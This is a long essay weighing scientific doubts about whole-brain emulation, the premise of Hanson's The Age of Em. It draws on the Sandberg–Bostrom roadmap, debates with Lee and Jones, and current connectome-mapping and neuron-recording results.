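# Scientific Doubts About Whole-Brain Emulation and the Premise of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

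## What The Age of Em assumes about copying brains

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model of every part that matters, and run the model. If the copy were good enough, it would behave much as the original person would have.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson asks what the world would look like if somebody could emulate a human brain in software. The book draws on his work as an economist at George Mason University, his master's degree in physics, and his nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He calls a working emulation of a particular human brain an "em". An em has the mental habits of the person it came from. Because it is software, its owner can copy it a million times or run it at a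 thousand times human speed. In Hanson's scenario, ems do nearly all the work, wages fall close to the cost of renting the hardware, and the economy doubles every month or so. The scenario assumes that somebody can make an em, and can do so cheaply.

### What there is to copy

A brain processes signals with cells called neurons. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called an axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, which are usually tiny gaps that the signal crosses in chemical form. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how whole groups of neurons respond. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses connecting them.

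The human brain is usually estimated to have about 86 billion neurons, but the number of connections between them is much less certain. Calum Chace's *Surviving AI* gives each neuron perhaps a thousand. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 technical report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a rounded figure of 100 billion neurons with ten thousand connections each, or 10^15 in all. Hanson asks for more than a connectome because a wiring map alone doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or what the neuromodulators are doing.

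### Three technologies and an old computer

Hanson thinks an em needs three technologies, none of them good enough yet. He describes them most fully in a talk reposted as HOPE English's *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers*. The first is plenty of cheap, fast, parallel computers. The second is scans of individual brains with enough spatial and chemical detail to show each cell's location, type and connections. The third is a computer model of each type of brain cell that works out the signals a cell sends from those it receives. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, adds that the scanners must also be fast and cheap.

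In rough outline, the scan would give a list of cells and their connections. For each cell, software would pick the model for that cell's type and tune it to what the scan showed about that cell. It would then link the models in the pattern of the connectome. The computer would advance the simulation a fraction of a millisecond at a time, feeding each model's output to the cells downstream, while a robot or virtual body supplied sights and sounds and carried out movements.

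Sandberg and Bostrom treat the middle step, turning images into a working model, as a separate capability alongside scanning and simulating. The step is hard enough to justify this, since the software has to trace every cell from one slice of tissue to the next, find the synapses, identify the cell types, and then estimate how living cells behaved from pictures of preserved ones. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. Simulating the body is easier than any of this. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual environment would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain needs.

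Hanson argues that people could emulate a brain without first understanding how the mind works. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he explains this to the science writer John Horgan by analogy with porting software. Suppose you have a program that runs only on an obsolete computer. You could watch it, guess how it works, and write a new program that does the same things. Or you could write an emulator, which makes a new computer behave like the old one, so that the old program runs unchanged and you never need to find out how it works. In Hanson's analogy, the brain's cells are the old computer and the mind is the old program.

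Horgan asked Hanson why engineers would be able to emulate brains if scientists can't explain them. Hanson replied that explanation comes in degrees. He said people understand a lot about muscle, bone and blood, and about the eyes and ears that exchange signals with the brain, and have built working replacements for many of these. To build an em, he argued, they would need to know how each cell type processes signals, but not why the result, at a higher level, is a person.

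I think the analogy is too kind to the engineer in one respect, however.

Someone emulating an old computer can consult a manual that lists every instruction the machine carries out, and the machine's designers made sure that nothing else about it affects the program. No such manual exists for a neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom agree with Hanson that knowing how the brain's parts respond is separate from knowing why they are arranged as they are, but they also say that emulation will require some understanding of function, if only to tell which data matter and whether a model works.

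In the comments under Bryan Caplan's review of *The Age of Em* at Econlib (2016), a reader named Tom West wrote that he couldn't imagine anyone achieving whole-brain emulation without a vastly better understanding of every component. With that understanding, he thought, people could simply remove an em's self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part to remove. The exchange matters to the book because Hanson assumes that brains stay poorly understood, so people can make only a limited set of tweaks to ems, which keeps them recognizably human.

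### Emulation, simulation and the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces its internal causes at some chosen level of detail. They define both formally. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. One rule takes the brain from each state to the next, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own rules F and G simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The difference matters for ems because a model that matches only the outputs people have checked could fail on tasks they haven't checked.

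This standard can't be met strictly, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences between the original and the copy grow until the two have diverged completely. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already in the brain. The copy will still diverge from the original, but only in ways the original might have changed anyway.

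*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford that Hanson attended. It sorts possible brain models into eleven levels of detail, from broad mental modules down to quantum interactions. For most levels, it estimates the memory and processing needed to emulate a human brain, and the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy the processing. It extrapolates those years from two computing trends as they stood in 2008, a faster one for supercomputers and a slower one for commodity machines.

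| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons firing, and their synapses | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in parts of neurons | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
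| 6 | Also metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Also where those complexes sit in the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

The arithmetic behind the table is simple. At level 5 the model divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments, spends a thousand operations on each, and updates them ten thousand times a second, which makes 10^22. Level 6 has ten times as many compartments and a hundred chemicals to follow in each, so the bill goes up a thousandfold. By level 10 there are 10^25 molecules to update 10^15 times a second. (The inputs for level 4 actually multiply out to 10^19, ten times the printed figure, but Sandberg and Bostrom reckon that a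 factor of ten costs only about five years.)

An informal poll at the workshop came out around levels 4 to 6, a range over which the processing demand grows ten-million-fold. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence about the brain because the group was small and already interested in brain emulation, but it shows that even interested people disagreed widely.

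The poll also rests on the assumption that some level of detail is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation, meaning that above some size, the brain's behaviour isn't sensitive to the details below. Computers have scale separation, so an emulator can work with bits and ignore the electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, however, predicting the large eddies requires simulating the small ones, and Sandberg and Bostrom say whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like that. Hanson argues that brains must be more like computers, because a signal-processing system has to keep its signals decoupled from the rest of its physical detail.

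### Four claims that are easy to run together

People who argue about whether ems are "realistic" may be arguing about any of these:

1. A computer could, in principle, emulate a human brain.
2. Somebody will manage it within about a century.
3. Ems will become cheap enough to replace human workers.
4. This will happen before other software can do most human jobs.

Even if the brain is a physical system that a computer can in principle model, it doesn't follow that anyone will scan one this century, or that the copy will cost less than a worker's salary.

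Hanson mostly assumes that whole-brain emulation is possible in principle. In the one chapter he gives to the book's assumptions, he takes it for granted that emulation works and that people can duplicate an em and speed it up or slow it down. The book's method is to suppose that ems are cheap to make, then apply standard science to see what follows.

The roadmap supports Hanson's assumption that emulations will be cheap less than it might seem to. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that computers could run full human emulations before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. But their dates are for a million-dollar machine, and on the same trends the price would take another seven to thirteen years to fall to ten thousand dollars. They also ranked several degrees of success, but left mostly unexamined the one Hanson's economy needs, an emulation that can perform all the tasks of some normally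 human job.

Hanson bases his estimate of a century on two arguments. He expects all three technologies to be ready by then, and in a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he argues from economic history. The forager economy doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming economy every thousand, and ours doubles every fifteen. If the pattern continues, growth should jump again sometime in the next century or so, to an economy that doubles roughly every month. But the pattern comes from only two past jumps, and at best it is evidence that something big is coming, not that ems will be the cause. Hanson doesn't regard the date as central, since the book would still apply if ems took several centuries, provided nothing else had taken the jobs first.

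Much depends on the last claim on the list, that emulation will come first, and Hanson does argue for this one. He concludes from past rates of progress in other kinds of artificial intelligence that such software will be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems appear. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) summarizes the premise as the view that AI is really hard and won't arrive in time to shape the future that ems will shape.

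Some of Hanson's most sympathetic readers wanted more than this. Sandberg, who had co-written the roadmap and thinks the case for emulation is fairly strong, complains in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* that Hanson "spent too little effort bolstering the plausibility". He says the result looks a bit too much like what the philosopher Alfred Nordmann called if-then ethics, which makes an outrageous assumption and carefully works out its consequences. Caplan is harsher. He grants the technology for the sake of argument and spends his review attacking the social science, but at the end he calls the whole era "astronomically unlikely". He gives no reasons for that judgment there, so it mainly shows how much two friendly economists can disagree.

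### One scenario, and the odds Hanson gave it

Hanson would say that he didn't set out to defend the premise. Futurists who use scenarios usually write several to cover a range of outcomes, but he wrote one and tried to make its parts consistent. He chose the most likely option when one clearly stood out, and tended to choose the simplest to analyse when several seemed about equally likely. He told Horgan that if the future deserves a hundred books of scenarios, then any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves a book, and that ems meet that standard.

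Sandberg warns that each detail added to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. Hanson accepts that detail makes his scenario less likely, and puts the chance of that exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. He hopes his analysis will be useful across many similar futures, and expects it to inform at least 30 percent of them if his key assumptions hold.

Without those assumptions, the figure is lower. Sandberg and Alexander both quote it from the book as at least 10 percent, but Hanson, quoting the same passage in a later blog post, gives at least 5 percent. The discrepancy may come from different editions. Alexander's review came out in May 2016, shortly before the hardback's publication date of 1 June, so he was probably reading an advance copy. A revised paperback with four new sections and 18 percent more text followed in June 2018. Hanson's later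 post also raises his own estimate to 80 percent.

Hanson's original numbers give a rough idea of how likely he then thought his premise was. If the book is useful only in futures where its assumptions hold, the overall chance that it proves useful is 30 percent multiplied by the chance that the assumptions are true. An overall figure of 10 percent then implies a one in three chance that the assumptions are true, and a figure of 5 percent implies one in six. These estimates are only approximate, because Hanson stated both of his numbers as minimums and the book could be of some use even if ems never come.

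## Arguments from theory: must a copy include the molecules?

Nobody expects to copy a brain atom by atom, so anyone who builds an em must leave something out. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, the technology writer Timothy Lee (2011) thinks this is enough to make the idea fail. He wrote after hearing Hanson talk about "porting" brains on the economics podcast EconTalk, and his argument starts with why old video games still run on new machines.

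The designers of a games console specified which details matter, so a programmer can copy its behavior exactly without simulating the physics of its chips. Neurons have no such specification, so anyone modeling a brain has to guess which details matter. Lee thinks these guesses will never be perfect, so each model neuron will behave a little differently from the real one, and the small errors will compound across the whole brain, as they do in weather forecasts.

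The last two steps are weaker than they look. Without a specification, engineers would have to find out by experiment what matters in a neuron, but it doesn't follow that they would fail. Errors also don't always grow. TJ Parker, a reader commenting on Lee's post, pointed out that people simulate physical devices very accurately even though the arithmetic rounds off at every step, because many small errors stay small. Whether a brain model's errors would grow depends on how brains work.

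### Why Hanson expects brains to be easier than weather

Hanson, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, replies that evolution did design brains, in the sense that it selected them over millions of years to process signals. He defines a signal processor as a system that maintains some intended relation between inputs and outputs. Any such system is also a physical object that can vary in far more ways than its signals use. A microphone cable, for example, has a temperature, a shape and many moving atoms, while the signal in it is one changing voltage. If the temperature affected the voltage, the sound would suffer, so a good cable keeps the two separate. Hanson calls this separation decoupling, and thinks brains must have a lot of it, since a brain whose signals shifted with every physical detail would be useless.

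If Hanson is right, a model needs only the signal dimensions and each brain part's mapping from input signals to output signals. Weather forecasters can't expect the same shortcut, because weather wasn't selected to process signals. Hanson allows an exception for signal processors that benefit from randomness, which they can get by coupling to almost any stray detail. He also admits that nobody knows how many signal dimensions a brain has, only that they are a tiny fraction of its physical degrees of freedom.

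This admission matters because even "a tiny fraction" could be too much for anyone ever to model. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap counts about 10^25 molecules in a brain. A modeller who kept only one in a million would still have 10^19 quantities to track, or ten thousand for every synapse.

Hanson's evidence for decoupling is that people go on functioning after a blow to the head, and can do most of what most jobs require while on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. This shows that brains tolerate some kinds of disturbance, but about a hundred micrograms of LSD will transform a person's perceptions for hours. Hanson could fairly say that LSD acts on serotonin receptors, which clearly carry signals. But then an engineer has to learn which details are signals by seeing which ones matter, and can't work that out in advance from the decoupling argument. A drugged brain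 also keeps all its mechanisms for compensating, and a simplified model might lack some of them.

Adrian Thompson's experiments at the University of Sussex in the 1990s bear on whether selection produces decoupling. He used artificial evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. The winning circuit worked, but it exploited quirks of that particular chip. Some cells with no wired path to the output still affected the result, and the circuit did worse on a different part of the same chip. Thompson later scored candidate circuits on several chips at different temperatures, and evolution then found one that worked in all those conditions.

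Selection tends to make a system insensitive to whatever varies during selection. Brains have to work despite fevers, ageing and genetic differences, which supports Hanson. But each brain also spends a lifetime adjusting its synapses to its own particular cells, much as Thompson's first circuit adapted to one patch of one chip. Making an em would transfer those adjustments to generic simulated cells.

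### Ears, eyes and proteins

Hanson's favourite example in 2011 was the artificial ear, which 200,000 people then had. A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone, splits it into frequency bands, and stimulates the auditory nerve through at most a couple of dozen electrodes. It serves most of the same practical purposes as a natural ear, though it doesn't match one exactly or model the physics of the inner ear in detail.

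Lee, in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, calls the example "inapt". Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electricity, and they built a device that does the ear's job in a very different way, rather than scanning an ear and porting it. They could do this because they knew what the ear does, whereas nobody can specify what an arbitrary piece of cortex does.

Lee is right about this, and a cochlear implant also relies on a living brain to adapt to it. Its few electrodes do the job of roughly 3,500 sensory cells, and patients often need months of practice to understand speech well, during which the brain does much of the adapting. An em would have no living brain to compensate for the faults of its artificial parts. It might adapt to its own errors if its builders had modelled learning correctly, but learning is among the hardest things to model. Implants are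 therefore decent evidence that brains can cope with poor inputs, but only weak evidence that anyone can replace the brain's interior.

Hanson also expected artificial eyes soon, but they have developed more slowly. The Argus II, a retinal implant with 60 electrodes, went on sale in Europe in 2011 and won American approval in 2013. It let blind users see patches of light and dark, and its maker abandoned it by the end of the decade. A newer implant, PRIMA, works much better. It is a two-millimetre chip with 378 pixels that sits under the retina. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people who completed a year with it had meaningfully better visual acuity. Hanson was right that artificial eyes would work to some extent, but PRIMA relies on surviving retinal cells as well as the patient's brain.

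Lee's larger complaint is that Hanson had changed his claim. As Lee understood him on EconTalk, Hanson said engineers could scan a brain and run it without knowing how it works. Now Hanson said they first had to identify its key signals and mappings, which sounds a lot like knowing how it works. In an addition to his post, Hanson answers, as he later answered Horgan, that engineers need only model how each cell type processes signals. He adds that such models already exist for some types. This position is consistent, but it relies heavily on cell types. If two cells of the same type respond differently, the engineer needs to know how each one responds and can't learn that from the type alone.

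Lee had by then replaced his weather example, which his readers disliked "largely for good reasons", with proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists knew the components and much of the chemistry, but computers couldn't reliably predict the shape. Lee noted that computer scientists class the general problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the chains get longer. He concluded that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes".

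Less than ten years later, in 2020, AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurement. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for roughly 200 million proteins. A commenter named Peter had already objected in 2011 that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and that typical cases may be much easier, and Lee accepted the caveat. The protein chains in cells are not arbitrary, because evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably. This supports Hanson's general view that evolved systems are more tractable than they first appear, although Hanson himself had set proteins aside on the grounds that they are not signal processors.

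AlphaFold 2, however, learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had already measured, together with the sequences of related proteins, rather than computing the motion of every atom. In the roadmap's terms, it simulates the outcome of folding without emulating the process. Lee's narrower claim, that knowing the parts and the rules doesn't guarantee an efficient way to predict the whole, held up fairly well, but he was wrong to infer that no other way would be found. A model could similarly predict what neurons do without simulating their molecules, if researchers could record enough neural activity to train it.

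### Jones and the molecules

Richard Jones makes the more technical case. Danaylov (2016) introduces him in *Richard Jones on Against Transhumanism* as a Fellow of the Royal Society and an experimental physicist who studies polymers and large biological molecules. At the outset of *Your mind will not be uploaded*, Jones accepts that the brain is a computer of a sort, sees no need for new physics to explain it, and expects somebody to map all the connections in a dead human brain within decades. He is still nearly certain that nobody now alive will be uploaded, and he doubts, with less certainty, that it could ever happen.

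Jones begins with the processor in a mobile phone. No two processors are identical at the atomic scale, and nobody could simulate one atom by atom, but engineers can still predict their outputs. This is possible because designers deliberately gave the circuit elements sharp thresholds, creating a digital layer in which the ones and zeros stay the same despite considerable atomic variation. Jones sees no reason to expect such a layer in a brain, where processing information physically rebuilds the processor as connections form and disappear and synapses strengthen and weaken.

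Jones's best argument is about synapses. A modeller can write an equation for how a synapse behaves, but its parameters differ from one synapse to the next and change with use. Unless the modeller understands what the molecules are doing, those parameters have to be measured at each synapse, which Jones says experimenters can't do in a living brain.

Jones argues that the basic unit of biological computing is the molecule. Ion channels are proteins that open or close as the voltage across a cell's membrane changes. Other proteins release neurotransmitters, receive them, and adjust the synapse afterwards. Jones cites a 1995 paper by the biologist Dennis Bray, which described how a protein can act as a logic gate: a chemical binds to it, its shape changes, and it starts or stops producing another chemical, which can switch the next protein. An amoeba, which has no neurons, finds food this way.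 Neurons added fast electrical signals to this chemical system without replacing it. So Jones thinks a true simulation has to specify where the relevant molecules are, how many there are, and what state they are in. That level of detail is towards the bottom of the roadmap's table, between levels 8 and 10.

Jones's conclusion doesn't quite follow. A phone chip works by moving electrons, yet engineers don't simulate each one. A copy of a brain could likewise leave out individual molecules if a few numbers per synapse captured their effects. Neurons do have one fairly sharp threshold, since a cell either fires or doesn't, but synaptic strength varies by degree. If ten one-byte numbers were enough for each of the roadmap's 10^15 synapses, they would fill 10,000 terabytes, the same as the roadmap's memory figure for level 5. Storing the numbers would be easy, but measuring them in a slice of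 dead tissue might not be, so Jones's argument is much stronger as a worry about scanning than as a worry about computing power.

Jones also argues from randomness. Water molecules constantly bombard every protein in a cell, which makes molecular computing noisy. He speculates that this noise ultimately comes from quantum fluctuations, through the weak forces between molecules. He combines this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's suggestion that some quantum unpredictability goes back to the unknowable starting state of the universe. If both ideas held, uploading might be impossible in principle. Jones offers this "only very tentatively", and he rejects the better-known theory that the brain is a quantum computer. The philosopher Corry Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, had already asked whether randomness in neurons might rule out complete emulation. Even if Jones's speculation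 is correct, it mainly shows that nobody could predict a particular brain. It gives no reason to think that a model with a different source of random numbers would fail.

Jones later reviewed *The Age of Em*. He admired the world-building and thought that, with a plot and characters, it could have made a series of novels. Hanson took the review to mean that Jones trusted physics outside current experience but not anthropology, economics or the principles of engineering. Hanson said he would rather rely on the experts in each field. Jones complained on Twitter that this was arguing from authority, and pointed to the 4,000 words of technical argument in his earlier essay.

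Hanson answered the essay's main claims in *Reply to Jones on Ems*. The essay claims that brains lack a clean layer because nobody designed them. Hanson replies that evolution does design, and that it uses modules, since bodies have organs and cells have parts with separate functions. The essay also claims that information remodels the brain, and he replies that it can remodel some reprogrammable chips too. He points out that bones, muscles, lungs and blood also consist of molecules, yet people have built working replacements for many organs without modelling them at that scale. He says that randomness is easy to emulate, and that most people who think ems possible already expect scans to need a lot of chemical detail. He calls an objection that would apply equally to an artificial lung "generic skepticism".

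The charge is fair against the claim about designers but not against the claim about synapses, which Hanson never really answers. An artificial hip has to bear weight, but the old hip held no learned skills for it to reproduce. An em is valuable because it has the skills of one particular person, and those skills depend on how that person's brain differs from other brains. The comparison with chips doesn't answer the claim about synapses either, because a reprogrammable chip changes only in ways its manufacturer documented. Still, once Hanson grants that scans need chemical detail, he and Jones agree that a wiring map isn't enough, and they disagree only about how much more a scan must capture.

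### Predicting a person or doing the job

Jones and Hanson disagree partly because they want different things from a copy. Jones wants a simulation that accurately predicts what the individual will do and convinces an observer that it has captured who they are. Hanson wants a copy that can do a job, and says the equivalent of "human brains on mild drugs" would be good enough to replace people in most of the economy.

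Jones's standard is hard to reconcile with his own account of randomness, because even a perfect physical duplicate of a noisy brain would soon diverge from the original. One of Lee's readers, Joshua Grass, compared this to running one program twice with different random numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard allows for this divergence.

Two runs of a network can differ in which neurons fire and still almost always give the same answer. Suppose a made-up network of 1,000 "left" neurons and 1,000 "right" neurons has to remember whether a light came on to the left or the right. Its answer is whichever group fires more. While it remembers "left", each left neuron has a 60 percent chance of firing in any tenth of a second and each right neuron a 50 percent chance, all independently. If the network runs twice with different noise, about 980 of the 2,000 neurons will fire in one run and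 stay silent in the other in any given tenth of a second. Yet the left group leads by 100 spikes on average, and chance typically shifts that lead by only about 22, so each reading gives the wrong answer about three times in a million.

The weather analogy therefore shows less than Lee wanted. It gives good reason to think an em would soon diverge from the person it was copied from, but Hanson doesn't need the em to keep matching that person. A commenter called Dan, who evidently knew the field, explained under Lee's post that forecasters already deal with such divergence. They run a model ten times from slightly different starting points, and if it snows over Peoria in three of the runs, they report a 30 percent chance. The model can still produce a realistic climate even though it can't predict the weather on a given day next month.

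But in the example the model has the firing rates right, and Lee was worried about models that are wrong. Suppose a simplification lowers the left neurons' chance of firing from 60 to 55 percent. The average lead falls to 50 spikes, and the network now makes an error about once in 80 readings. At that rate, it would fail about 72 percent of the time at a task that needs a hundred correct readings in a row. Averaging over a thousand neurons reduces random noise but not an error that all of them share. The firing rates in the example are also fixed, whereas a real brain learns, so a mistake in the learning rules could build up over weeks without showing in a short test.

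Hanson's scenario could tolerate some errors that build up slowly. In Hanson's summary of the book, the first people scanned are at the peak of their careers, and most ems are temporary copies that end after a short task. An early em could start out already trained, work for an hour, and be replaced by a fresh copy before its errors had built up very far. This wouldn't help if the em couldn't do the first hour's work, and Hanson's economy still needs some ems that learn on the job.

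### Minds without bodies

Eli Dourado, a former student of Hanson's, is willing to suppose that the copying works, but argues in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy* that a mind bought for cheap labour would rapidly go insane. He thinks human minds are already badly suited to modern life, and cites a figure of fifteen percent of people in developed countries being severely depressed. Moving from an office to a computer would be a far bigger change than moving from the savanna to an office. Engineers could simulate a good diet, sunlight and exercise, but for each factor they controlled there might be thousands they had never considered.

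Few advocates of emulation propose a mind with no body. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) includes "an adequate virtual or real embodiment" in its definition, and Eth, Foust and Whale's *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (2013) lists simulating a body and environment among four essential technologies. Hanson told Gizmodo that most ems would do desk jobs in virtual offices and spend almost all their leisure in virtual reality.

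A virtual office deals with the lack of a body better than with the thousands of unknown factors. Hormones and signals from the gut affect mood, and a programmer who didn't know about one of them would leave it out. Short working lives might help again, since an em restarted each morning from a sane copy has only a day to break down. An em economy could also, in principle, run on copies of the few people who coped best. But if every em lacked the same chemical signal and broke down within minutes, choosing different people to scan would not fix the problem, and the engineers would have to find out what was missing.

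## Laboratory evidence: what has been scanned, recorded and simulated

In 2016 the neuroscientist Daniel Levitin reviewed *The Age of Em* for the Wall Street Journal and found only one weak point. If people were close to emulating human brains, he wrote, "you'd think that by now we'd already have emulated ant brains". Hanson quoted the passage and the praise around it in *Wall Street Journal on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

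Anyone can check the objection against laboratory results, and it doesn't depend on any theory of what brains are. An ant has roughly a quarter of a million neurons. The closest well-studied brain is the fruit fly's, with about 140,000, so the fly is the fairest test. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys progress since the 2008 roadmap in worms, fish larvae, flies, mice and humans. Hanson's three technologies have advanced at very different speeds.

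### Scanning

To map an animal's brain, technicians kill the animal and use chemicals to preserve the structure of its brain tissue. They stain the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope, with pixels of about ten nanometres, small enough to show individual synapses. Software aligns the photographs and traces each cell from one slice to the next. People then proofread the result, because the software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one.

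Proofreading takes most of the effort because tiny error rates add up. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices if each slice is 20 nanometres thick. Software that loses track of an axon once in every 50,000 slices, on average, will break about 63 percent of such axons at least once. Some human axons are far longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome in 1986, for the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The work took 15 years. Their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens, and they pieced the map together from several worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten more. In 2024, a consortium finished mapping the brain of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million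 synapses, after 33 person-years of proofreading.

In September 2026, the Janelia research campus, Cambridge University and Google published a map of the entire central nervous system of a male fly. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons and took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which matters for getting a simulated brain to move a simulated body.

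A well-funded team can now map an insect's wiring, but maps of mammal brains still cover only small samples. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. By January 2025 people had proofread about 1,700 of the axons. The largest human sample is about the same size and comes from tissue removed during epilepsy surgery. It has about 16,000 cells, of which people have fully proofread 104.

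Zanichelli and colleagues give the human sample as 0.00007 percent of the brain in one place and 0.000001 percent in another. One cubic millimetre out of 1,200 cubic centimetres is about 0.00008 percent, so the first figure is about right and the second is about eighty times too small.

### What a human map would cost

The price per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in today's money for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on fish larvae. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives about the same price for flies, but estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron, which is bigger and has more branches. Proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours for a mouse neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same research, extends the trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030.

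| Price per neuron | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

At $100 a neuron, scanning a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, which nobody is going to pay. At $1 a neuron it would still cost $86 billion, but Hanson's economy doesn't need many scans, because the owner of one em can copy it a million times. Spread over a million copies, the scan would cost $86,000 per copy, about what some employers pay a worker for a year.

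According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging for a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron, and the whole project could take 17 years.

Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, tracing software that raised proofreading speed 84-fold on one high-quality set of images. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of human proofreading, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million at the outsourced rate of $10 an hour. A human brain would take 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion. Schons now thinks a team could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, which is consistent with this estimate, but nobody has yet mapped even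 a fiftieth of a mouse brain this way.

Storing images of a whole human brain at two bytes for every ten-nanometre cube would take about 2.4 zettabytes, while the world's total storage capacity in 2025 was around 16 zettabytes. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons. That would leave about 19 exabytes, enough to fill several very large data centres.

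Hanson also wants chemical detail, and electron microscopes show very little of it. Expansion microscopy may supply more. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, which enlarges the tissue sixteen-fold or more, so an ordinary light microscope can pick out synapses and fluorescent labels on particular proteins. In 2025 one team used this method to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, but the team's microscope was standard and fairly cheap, so a big laboratory could buy hundreds.

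### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes a connectome as a table of numbers A(i,j), each counting the synapses from neuron j to neuron i. These counts leave out the synapse strengths that Hanson already wants from a scan, as well as how long each signal takes and how easily the receiving neuron fires. Electron micrographs also show little about which receptors are at a synapse, and the same transmitter can have different effects on different receptors. Neuromodulators are even harder to account for, because they can act on cells that have no synapse with the neuron releasing them.

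This missing information matters a lot in the worm. One team activated worm neurons one by one with light while recording from the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons were also releasing chemicals outside their synapses. The worm's genes code for more than 300 small signalling proteins called neuropeptides, and none of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them.

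Some of the missing values can be estimated from anatomy. Holler and colleagues (2021) combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. This is probably the best available answer to Jones's worry that modellers would have to measure every synapse in a living brain. But the study covers only one region, and it gives a synapse's strength at one moment without showing how experience would change it.

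Some evidence also supports Hanson's reliance on cell types. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from electron microscopy, gave all cells of a type the same electrical settings, and adjusted those settings until the network could detect motion in film clips. The model neurons then responded much as real ones do. But the team had to know what the circuit was for before training it, and Hanson says em builders won't need to know this.

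When anatomy can't determine the value of a parameter in a model, researchers have to record living neurons and adjust the model until it matches the recordings. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings in the worm cover about half of its neurons for minutes at a time, partly because a crawling worm swings its head nearly twice its own width every second.

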